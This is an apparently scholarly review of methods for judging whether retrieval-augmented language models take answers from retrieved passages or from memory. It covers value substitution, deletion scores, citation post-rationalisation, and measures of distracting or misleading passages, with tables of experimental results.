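Suppose someone asks when *The Origin of Species* came out, and both the retrieved passages and the model's answer give 1859. An evaluator changes 1859 to 1884 throughout the passages and asks again. If the model now answers 1884, the date almost certainly came from the passages. If it still answers 1859, the date came from parametric knowledge, because the prompt no longer contains it.

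Abbas and colleagues call this counterfactual value substitution. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1 model on 800 questions from ASQA, with five retrieved passages per question and a prompt that taught the models to cite them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that is in both the model's answer and the passages.
2. Skip the question if it also contains the number, since the model could read it there.
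3. Replace the number throughout the passages and their titles with a false one. Years move by 18 to 40 years.
4. Have the model answer again.
5. Label the answer "context" if it gives the false number and "memory" if it gives the original. Discard it if it gives neither.

When the passages said that the first iPhone came out in 1967, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave 1967 as the year. When they gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, the same model correctly answered that the empire began in 1037, but cited two of the edited passages.

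| Model | Labelled answers | From memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, presumably because they store more facts. But Llama did so nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size isn't the only factor.

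The shares also depend on how far the new number is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues shifted dates by 2 to 5 years, the share for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.2% to 4.6%. When they shifted them by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3%. A model that rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the passage when the date was believable. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence, and they think the smallest change comes closest to measuring where answers come from.

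The 14-billion-parameter model often flagged the edits. In 140 answers, it gave the false number, added the one from its memory, and said that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise the model's share of answers attributed to memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither label fits very well, since these answers clearly drew on both the passage and the model's memory.

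### The titles that nobody edited

In their first version of the test, Abbas and colleagues replaced numbers in the passages' text but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. The test labelled a model "memory" if it took 2016 from the title, even though the title was part of the context.

Abbas and colleagues found the error when they compared their labels with judgements from people who had not seen those labels. The two disagreed on 18 of 97 answers, and the error caused 15 of those disagreements. The researchers then edited the titles too and dropped questions that contained the number.

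| Model | Questions | Share from memory, titles unedited | Share from memory, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |

The error roughly doubled the ASQA shares overall. Its effect on ELI5 and QAMPARI looks even larger, but the corrected shares come from only four ELI5 answers and three QAMPARI answers. Before the correction, the similar figures across datasets had looked like a stable finding to Abbas and colleagues.

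Claim removal has a similar weakness, since a date that the evaluator deletes from the list of claims may still be in the question.

### Citations added to remembered answers

The date in the Seljuk answer did not come from the passages the answer cited. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, meaning that a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite.

In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model already knew the answer and cites the first document because it agrees with that answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader can't detect the problem. If it cites the second because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is also incorrect, which a reader can notice.

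In Abbas and colleagues' test, the four largest models put citations on 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as on claims from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no help in telling the two kinds of claim apart.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looked for the cause in the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B. Van Dort and Heuss ran the model on pairs of prompts that asked the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and recorded whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation after its answer.

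Copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name in the question when the same name is in the document, and the mark makes a citation more likely. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that adds a citation can run alongside the one that produces the answer.

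That is a plausible mechanism for post-rationalisation, but the evidence comes from one model and mostly from very simple prompts. A shared name is also a reasonable clue that a document is relevant, so a citation based on it will often be correct.

Training models to answer correctly doesn't seem to stop them from moving their citations to the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan repeated their planted-words test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5 7B by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations detectably less often than the original model, though the test could have missed a change of a few percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the passage containing the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

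### How well removal detects an answer from memory

Abbas and colleagues had labels for where each answer came from, so they could use them to test other methods. If a drop in probability shows reliance on the context, the drop should be smaller for answers from memory than for answers from the passages. AUROC measures how reliably the size of the drop separates the two.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Range across models |
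|---|---|---|
| Check whether any passage entails the claim | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Delete one passage at a time, score the sentence | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Delete all passages, score the sentence | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Delete all passages, score only the disputed number | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.88 |

The second row shows leave-one-out, using the largest drop from any single passage. It did only slightly better than chance. Abbas and colleagues ran Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite only on Qwen2.5 7B, where it scored 0.507, compared with 0.541 for leave-one-out on the same claims.

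The last row compares the model's predictions for the disputed number, $v$, with and without the retrieved context. In terms of log-probability, the contrast is

$$\ln P(v\mid C,Q,\text{answer so far})-\ln P(v\mid Q,\text{answer so far}).$$

This version had a mean AUROC of 0.77. The 0.79 comes from the change in entropy at the same position.

About half of the improvement over leave-one-out comes from deleting all the passages, so that no remaining passage can supply the same fact. The other half comes from scoring only one token. A sentence in these answers has about a dozen tokens, and averaging over all of them dilutes a change in the date token. Abbas and colleagues didn't test the remaining combination, deleting one passage at a time and scoring only the disputed number, which would be the closest match to an improved version of SCORE.

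Their token contrast also had an advantage because they already knew which number to score. When they instead scored every number in an answer from Qwen2.5 7B and used the largest change, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

The failure of entailment checking in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues mainly shows that these checkers overlook a changed date. They argue instead that checking can't work because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. This is true of ordinary retrieval, but in their experiment the edited passages disagreed with the remembered answers. The cited passage contained the answer's number in none of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5 7B gave from memory, compared with 96.5% of its cited answers from context. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the entailment model gave the answers from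 memory a higher average score, 0.329 against 0.214. The argument that even a perfect checker would fail on unedited passages is sound, but it doesn't depend on this result.

### Knowledge and use

The token contrast is the best of these methods, but it mostly detects whether the model already knew the answer. If a model gives "1037" a probability of 0.95 with no passages, adding a passage can't raise it much. The contrast will be small whether the model takes the date from the passage or ignores the passage.

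Abbas and colleagues' results support this. Measurements taken only without the passages identified answers from memory nearly as well as the contrast between the two conditions, while those taken only with the passages did no better than chance. On the five larger models, the entropy at the disputed number without any context had a mean AUROC of 0.77, the same as the change in entropy when the context was added. Almost all the useful information was therefore in the model's state before it received any evidence.

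A model can know a fact and still answer from the passage. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims. After the passages were edited to give a false number, it repeated the original for only 29 of these claims and followed the passage for the other 191. An evaluator who attributed all 220 answers to memory because the model already knew them would, by this test, be wrong about 87% of them.

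Among those 220 claims, the AUROC of the token contrast was only 0.651. It was 0.812 among the 205 claims that the model couldn't produce without passages, but only six of those answers came from memory. The method therefore works worst on facts that the model knows and the passages also contain, which is where evaluators need it most.

It is also not accurate enough to warn readers about individual citations. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory. If missing an answer from memory is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of flags that are correct exceeds $1/(1+c)$. That threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad.

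In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object to tests like substitution for a different reason. When a passage contradicts what a model knows, the answer shows how the model resolves the conflict, which may not be how it behaves when the two agree. They instead collected examples in which only one source was available. If the model could recall a name, they removed every mention of it from the passage, and if it couldn't, they left the name in. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal values as it began its answer.

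On new examples, the classifier scored 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, and up to 0.96 when it used the internal values at the end of the name. Brink and colleagues then applied it to questions the model could answer from either source. It classified 87.1% of those answers as coming from the context.

That is very close to the 87% of known answers that changed with the passage in Abbas and colleagues' test, and the two methods have different weaknesses. When an answer is available from both the prompt and the model's memory, nobody knows which one the model used, so the classifier's judgement can't be checked. The classifier may also react simply because the answer appears in the prompt. When Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the classifier's score fell to 0.724. Still, both results suggest that models usually take a fact from the prompt when it is there,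 even if they could have recalled it.

### Teaching the model the facts

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller scored the same passages before and after a model learned the relevant facts. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion.

The test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from a collection the researchers used to train the models further and three from a collection they left out of that training. GPT-4o chose the most relevant passages and joined them into one smooth document, with a record of where each part came from.

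The training raised Llama's accuracy with no passages in the prompt from 42.2% to 76.6%, and that of the smaller Qwen model from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Trinh and colleagues compared four scoring methods. ContextCite, AttriBoT's version of leave-one-out, and TracLLM all use the probability of the response. TracLLM combines the effect of deleting a passage from the full context with the effect of adding it to an empty one. The fourth method, TokenShapley, compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context.

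After training, the scores from all three probability-based methods shifted downward, while TokenShapley's barely changed. This is expected, because removing a passage lowers the answer's probability less when the model can already answer the question. TracLLM's extra step of adding a passage to an empty context helps with duplicated passages, but it can't help here, because the model still has its knowledge when the context is empty.

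TokenShapley's stability isn't necessarily a strength, because a score that hardly responds to what the model depends on will also hardly change when the model depends on something else. On HotpotQA questions with the Llama model, deleting TokenShapley's top-ranked passage lowered the response's log-probability by only about 2% as much as deleting ContextCite's.

### What the four metrics measure

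Trinh and colleagues designed four metrics for this experiment. The first tests whether a method finds the passages that an untrained model needs. Let $A$ be accuracy, and let "top" be the one, two or three highest-scoring passages. Then

$$\text{utility}=\frac{A_{\text{top only}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{removal impact}=\frac{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{without top}}}{A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{none}}}.$$

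The base-model context attribution score is the geometric mean of the share of the full context's gain that a passage recovers alone and the share lost when it is removed. For example, the passage that AttriBoT ranked highest for Qwen3 32B recovered 56% of the gain alone, but removing it lost only 7%, which gives a score of 0.20. The passage was sufficient for many questions but rarely necessary, because the other passages contained much of the same information.

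The second metric, cross-model consistency, compares a method's ranking of the six passages before and after training. It equals 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.32, so for some methods the rankings before and after training were barely more similar than random ones.

It is less clear that the new knowledge caused the reordering. If a trained model no longer needs any of the passages, their scores may all be close to zero, and tiny disturbances will determine their order. Training also changes a model in other ways. TokenShapley's rankings agreed at only 0.42 to 0.46 even though its scores had barely changed. Training the same models on unrelated text and comparing the rankings again would show how much of the reordering comes from training itself.

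The third metric, the attribution preservation score, is the harmonic mean of the first two, so a method cannot score well by giving the same bad ranking twice.

The fourth, source separation precision, tests whether a passage's score can show which collection it came from. For leave-one-out, Trinh and colleagues set negative drops to zero, then labelled a passage "new" if its drop was at least a sixth of the total and "already learned" otherwise. All four methods scored about 0.5, which is chance, with a best result of 0.52. Changing the cut-off didn't help.

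This result is a fair warning against inferring a fact's source from its score, but the test's design made the result almost inevitable. The test uses only questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model answers correctly without any passages. The trained model therefore needs neither the new passages nor the ones it learned from, so deleting either kind should have little effect, and there is no reason to expect larger drops from one kind than the other.

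The cut-off also limits the score that even a correct method could get. Suppose one new passage supplied the answer and the other five had no effect. Leave-one-out would rightly give that passage the whole total, but it would label the two other new passages as already learned and so score four out of six, or 0.67.

### Whether a low score for a known fact is an error

Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores after training as a failure. In their example, a retrieved passage correctly states that the function `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. The model already knows this, so the passage gets a low score. A system that keeps only high-scoring passages would discard the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer, particularly since the advice depends on the version. Trinh and colleagues distinguish the effect of a passage's text from the contribution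 of the knowledge in it, and argue that a good score should stay high when that knowledge supports the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that nothing in the context should get credit for an answer the model gives from memory. By this principle, the score should instead fall after training, even though the passage hasn't changed, because the model no longer needs it to answer.

This second view is more consistent as an account of what causes an answer. A score that stays the same whatever the model knows measures support, so it is corroborative in Worledge and colleagues' terms. Trinh and colleagues say they adopt the contributive definition. They also call a passage necessary if removing it makes the answer wrong, and by that test a passage is no longer necessary once the model has learned its facts.

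Their practical worry is still justified. Someone who wants to show readers the evidence for an answer should select it by checking whether it supports the answer, not by deletion scores, because good evidence for well-known facts will get low deletion scores.

The strict view has its own problem, because something can cause an outcome without being needed for it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) discusses an example philosophers often use, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, yet most people would say Suzy's throw was the cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that any test that removes one possible cause and looks for a change in the outcome fails in such cases.

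A model may read a date from a passage even when it already knows the date from training. If the passage is deleted, the model can give the same answer from memory, so an unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored the passage.

The standard solution is to hold part of the actual situation fixed. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. The equivalent for a language model would be to delete the passage while keeping the model's memory from affecting the answer. But this is legitimate only if memory played no part in the original answer, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

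Testing the model before training comes close to testing it without relevant memory, since it lacks much of the knowledge that could replace a passage. A high score for a passage at this stage shows that the passage can supply the answer when memory can't. If the score is low after training, the model can answer from memory without the passage. Both scores may be correct, but they don't show whether the trained model used the passage or its memory when it had both.

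Low scores also don't imply that the model answered from memory, even though Cohen-Wang and colleagues' principle is that answers from memory should produce low scores. The clearest evidence is Abbas and colleagues' 191 claims, for which the model knew the original number but still changed its answer when the passage changed.

### Deleting and replacing the same claim

An evaluator can change the context by deleting a claim or by replacing a fact, and doing both to the same claim narrows down what a low drop means. For example, an evaluator might delete the claim that gives a date, then restore it and replace the date with a believable false one wherever it occurs.

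| Drop after deletion | Answer after replacement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | New date | The model needed the claim and followed it |
| Small | New date | The model follows the text but has another source for the date, in memory or in another claim |
| Small | Old date | The model answers from memory |
| Large | Old date | The claim helped the model recall the date, or the model rejected the new one |

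An evaluator who only deletes claims can't distinguish the second row from the third, but the difference matters to people who depend on the system. The answer would repeat an error in the retrieved text in the second case and omit a correction to that text in the third.

Replacement has a large practical advantage for SCORE because it requires only the text of the new answer. An evaluator could therefore run it directly on GPT-4o or Gemini instead of relying on a proxy model's probabilities.

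The main limitation of editing facts is that the test needs a specific detail to replace. About 70% of the ASQA answers contained a number that was also in the passages, but only 16.5% of the ELI5 answers did. ELI5 asks for explanations in several sentences, so its answers are more like SCORE's. An evaluator can change the height of a flood or the year of a storm, but it is much harder to write a believable false version of the claim that freeze-thaw cycles damage buildings. Facts like this are also the kind a model is most likely to know already.

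## Whether a negative drop shows distraction

A negative drop means that deleting a claim made the answer more probable. Shomee and colleagues write in their definition of the score that a negative value suggests the claim is "distracting or detrimental", but in their results they write that it indicates "distracting or redundant context".

Redundancy is a weak explanation for a negative drop, because deleting a claim that only repeats another should barely change the confidence. Harm is a stronger interpretation, but it depends on whether the answer is right, which the score doesn't measure. The evaluator holds the generator's answer fixed and the drop measures support for that answer, so a claim that makes a wrong answer less probable also gets a negative drop.

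### When the answer is wrong

Suppose someone asks when *The Origin of Species* came out, and the list contains two claims:

- **The true claim:** John Murray published *The Origin of Species* in 1859.
- **The false claim:** *The Origin of Species* first came out in 1871, the same year as *The Descent of Man*.

The generator follows the false claim and answers "1871". For simplicity, we treat each year as a single token, so the confidence in a year is its probability.

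| Claims in the prompt | Probability of "1871" | Probability of "1859" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| True claim only | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| False claim only | 0.90 | 0.06 |

These probabilities give the following drops:

| Claim removed | Drop when scoring "1871" | Drop when scoring "1859" |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 0.55 | −0.57 |
| True claim | −0.30 | 0.29 |

SCORE would apply to "1871" because the generator gave that answer. The false claim would look like excellent evidence, with a relative drop of 92%, and the true claim would look like a distraction, with one of −50%. The CU would be 0.125, so the retrieved text would appear useful even though it misled the generator.

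The two columns are almost mirror images because the two years share nearly all the probability. If they shared all of it, each drop for one year would be exactly the negative of the drop for the other:

$$P(1871\mid C)-P(1871\mid C\setminus\{c_j\})=-\bigl[P(1859\mid C)-P(1859\mid C\setminus\{c_j\})\bigr].$$

The sign therefore can't show harm unless the evaluator knows which year is correct. Even then, with three or more possible answers, a negative drop for a wrong answer doesn't show that the claim helped, since the claim may have supported a different wrong answer.

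Some evidence suggests that misleading text tends to get high influence scores. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, replaced one of five retrieved documents with false text and collected the questions that models then got wrong. The false document had the highest influence score in 86% of these cases. Their score compares how much a model's answers vary when it is given one document and when it is given all five, so the 86% figure doesn't carry over to leave-one-out. They could call the most influential document harmful only because they had limited the test to wrong answers.

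The lack of reference answers also weakens Shomee and colleagues' conclusion that most retrieved claims contribute constructively. Positive drops show that the claims supported GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers, but the scores don't show how many of those answers contained errors that the claims had caused.

### Harmless reasons for a negative drop

A claim can lower the answer's probability without doing harm, even when the answer is correct. Suppose the answer is "Charles Darwin" and one claim calls the author "C. R. Darwin". With that claim in the prompt, the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.60 as the first word and "C." a probability of 0.25. Without the claim, the probability of "Charles" rises to 0.80. If "Darwin" has a probability of 0.98 after "Charles" in both cases, deleting the claim raises the answer confidence from 0.77 to 0.89. The relative drop is −15%, although the claim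 is true and supports the answer.

Relevant documents don't always raise confidence. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) looked at questions that three models answered correctly both with no documents and with relevant ones. Relevant documents significantly raised the average log-probability per token in seven of twelve combinations of model and question set. In four of the other five, the average fell. None of those falls reflects a wrong answer, but some may come from different wording, because the models wrote a new answer each time.

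The changes in prompt length and claim position that come with any deletion can also move the confidence slightly. A few simple tests can separate these causes from a real pull towards another answer:

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claim order | Shuffle the list several times and measure the drop each time | The drops average about zero |
| Prompt length | Replace the claim with neutral text of the same length | The confidence stays where it was with the claim |
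| Wording of the answer | Add up the probabilities of several wordings of the same answer | The total doesn't rise when the claim is deleted |

Rerunning the same prompt helps little, because teacher forcing gives almost the same probabilities every time. The repeated runs have to vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the claims. If an evaluator shuffles the list 20 times and finds an average drop of −0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.010, the standard error is about 0.0022, so the claim may well have no effect. An average of −0.020 with the same spread would be very hard to explain by order alone.

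An evaluator should do fresh runs for the claim with the lowest drop in a long list before interpreting that drop. If 40 claims had no effect and their drops were pure noise, the lowest would typically be about two standard deviations below zero. That claim would look like a distraction only because the evaluator had picked out the lowest of the 40 drops.

Other removal experiments already measure their noise. *Re:CAP* (2026) switches off parts of a search system one at a time and highlights only changes larger than its noise estimate of 0.42 percentage points. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studies the removal of training documents. A model retrained with a different random seed answered only about 86% of the test facts, so the study compares each removal with a model retrained on all the documents. Without that control, the missing 14% would have looked like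 an effect of the removal.

Repeated runs and neutral text can show that a claim's content lowers the probability of the answer, but not whether the answer should have been more probable.

### Scoring the correct answer

The most direct solution is to keep the subtraction and change the answer. An evaluator who knows the correct answer can score it by teacher forcing even if the generator gave a different one. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the value of a retrieved passage $c_i$ as

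$$\phi_i=v(C)-v(C\setminus\{c_i\}),$$

where $v$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, or of the most probable one if several are acceptable. This is leave-one-out with a reference answer. In the example, the false claim now gets a negative value and the true claim a positive one, as they should.

Deng and colleagues found that about 80% of passages had values near zero. They kept only passages with positive values, which is a reasonable way to choose context when the values are known. But calculating the values requires the correct answer, which isn't available when a system is answering a real question, so they trained a small model to predict the values.

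*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) adds a single document to an empty context and measures the change in the model's confidence in the correct answer. Its test used 110,000 trivia questions and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The document raised confidence by more than 0.5 in about 70,000 question-document pairs, lowered it by more than 0.2 in about 150,000, and changed it by no more than 0.05 in 1.2 million. Because the cut-offs for rises and falls differ, these figures don't show that harmful documents outnumber helpful ones. Confidence can also fall a lot only if it started fairly high, so a misleading document may score near zero on a question the model couldn't answer without it.

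Testing a document alone can also miss harm that depends on other text. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) defines a distracting passage as one that misguides the model, even if the model would answer correctly with that passage alone. Deng and colleagues' measure can detect this harm because the rest of the context stays in the prompt.

### Confidence without a correct answer

Some methods try to identify harmful documents from the model's confidence alone. *LLM-Confidence Reranker* (2026) asks a model the same question several times and measures confidence as the share of answers that agree with the most common one. In its example, the question is who the US president is, and three of five answers are "Trump". When the model is given a document about Trump's 2025 inauguration, all five answers are "Trump". When it is given a document stating that Elon Musk has become president, no more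 than two of the five answers agree, so the method labels that document harmful.

The label is right because the false document only partly persuaded the model. If all five answers had changed to "Musk", the share would have risen to five of five and the method would have labeled the document helpful. The method would therefore give its best score to a false document that fully persuaded the model.

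Hua, Castellucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics*, tested how well confidence works as a substitute for a correct answer. They gave Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B a document that contained the answer, along with four others that were either the top search results or random documents. Both models did better with the random documents. Phi-4 answered 91.4% of questions correctly with random documents and 87.0% with search results, while Qwen answered 88.2% and 80.3%.

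Hua and colleagues then took the questions that a model answered correctly with only one of the two contexts, and predicted that the correct answer came from whichever context made the model more confident. With their best measure of confidence, which uses the entropy of selected tokens, this prediction was correct 66% of the time for Phi-4 and 69% for Qwen. With perplexity, the inverse of answer confidence, it was correct 59% and 63% of the time. Always choosing the random documents would have been correct 76% and 78% of the time. Unlike in SCORE, the models wrote a new answer for each context, but the result is still a strong reason not to treat a rise in confidence as a sign of a better answer.

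### Whether an irrelevant passage prompts an answer

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure distraction without scoring any answer to the question. They give a model one irrelevant passage and instruct it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is

$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p).$$

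A score near 0 means the model almost certainly declines to answer, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly attempts an answer. In practice, the calculation uses only the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so each passage takes one run.

Amiraz and colleagues tested seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on about 4,700 questions from four sets. They took some passages from Wikipedia searches and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others, including passages that described hypothetical situations, denied a wrong answer, or presented a wrong answer as only a possibility. Irrelevant passages that ranked higher in the search results were more distracting on average, and reranking the results with a stronger model made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting. This is a problem for search systems because the features that make a passage look relevant to the search can also mislead the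 model answering the question.

They then tested whether the score predicts errors. On one question set, they gave each model the passage containing the answer, either alone or with a distractor. Weak distractors scored below 0.2 and hard ones above 0.8.

| Model | Correct with the answer passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
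| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points in all seven models, even though the correct answer was in the prompt. This is good evidence that the score identifies harmful passages. In one case, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the distractor presented *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular but mistaken answer, and Falcon 3 3B gave that answer anyway.

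The formula doesn't subtract a baseline, so a high score could mean that the passage is distracting or just that the model rarely abstains. Falcon 3 3B often failed to follow the instruction to abstain, and most passages scored high with it. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score only to rank passages for the same question, where a low abstention rate would affect every passage alike. That is a fair defence of the rankings, but not of the fixed cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting the model's tendency to answer when given a neutral passage would help.

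The score also depends on knowing the correct answer, although the formula doesn't include it. Amiraz and colleagues used the correct answers to exclude any passage that stated or implied them. Without that step, a passage with the right answer would score close to 1, because the model should respond to it. The method is also hard to apply to single claims that are useful only in combination. A claim that Steven Wilson worked with King Crimson doesn't identify who released a solo album in 2011, so a model that answers "Steven Wilson" from that claim alone would seem distracted, even though the claim is part of the correct evidence.

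### Correct answers that change to a planted one

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, use the kind of edit that can test whether an answer came from memory, but they use it to count errors that the evidence caused. The test has four steps:

1. Ask a model each question without documents, and keep the questions it answers correctly.
2. Take a passage that supports the correct answer and edit one assertion so that it supports a particular wrong answer of the same type.
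3. Ask again with the edited passage in the prompt.
4. Count how often the model now gives the planted answer and not the correct one.

The misleading rate is this count divided by the number of questions the model answered correctly in step 1. Questions the model got wrong from the start therefore can't add to the rate.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 systems on three question sets, with two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the primary source even if they appeared mistaken. The soft one was to prefer the model's own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. These are some of the misleading rates on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the edited assertion:

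| System | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 26% |
| Search-R1, a model trained to use search | 50% | 41% |

The strict instruction gave a higher rate than the soft one for every system on every question set, with an average gap of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. Some of that gap is obedience, since the strict instruction tells the model to follow documents that look wrong. The rates under the soft instruction are therefore better evidence that models were misled against the user's wishes.

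The average rate also depended on where the edited assertion appeared in the passage. On TriviaQA, under the strict instruction, it was 37.0% when the assertion came at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. Moving a claim can therefore change its influence, which is a good reason to shuffle the list before interpreting a small drop.

A separate experiment with two 8-billion-parameter models tested whether the edit caused the planted answers. The models gave the planted answer at most 0.3% of the time with the original passage and 50% to 65% of the time with the edited one. If an evaluator held one of those wrong answers fixed and deleted the edited assertion, the drop would almost certainly be large and positive.

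The same models also benefited from following the text when it was accurate, correctly answering 70% to 73% of the questions they had got wrong without documents. Relying on a passage can therefore correct an answer or ruin it, depending on whether the passage is accurate.

### What would turn the sign into evidence of harm

Knowing whether the generator's answer is correct already makes the sign much more informative:

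| Generator's answer | Positive drop | Negative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The claim supported the correct answer | The claim favoured a wrong answer, or another wording of the correct one |
| Wrong | The claim contributed to the error | The claim favoured the correct answer, or a different wrong one |

Knowing the correct answer itself is better still, because the evaluator can then score that answer directly. If the drop for the correct answer stays negative across shuffled lists and several wordings, that is good evidence that the claim makes a correct answer less likely. To show that the claim caused an error, the evaluator also has to delete the claim, let the generator answer again, and find that a wrong answer repeatedly becomes right.

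Checking whether each claim is true isn't an adequate substitute, because a model may ignore a false claim or misread a true one. For example, a weaker model takes the claim about Wallace to mean that he wrote Darwin's book. Asking a language model to pick out bad passages also has limits. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that such judgements easily separated real evidence from passages written for other questions, but were less reliable on passages that stated a plausible wrong answer.

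SCORE's questions about natural hazards rarely have a single correct answer, so an evaluator usually can't replace the generator's text with a reference answer. But an expert could mark each sentence of the generator's answer as right or wrong, and the evaluator could calculate the drops for each sentence separately. If a claim had a large positive drop for a wrong sentence, it would be the first place to look for the source of the error.
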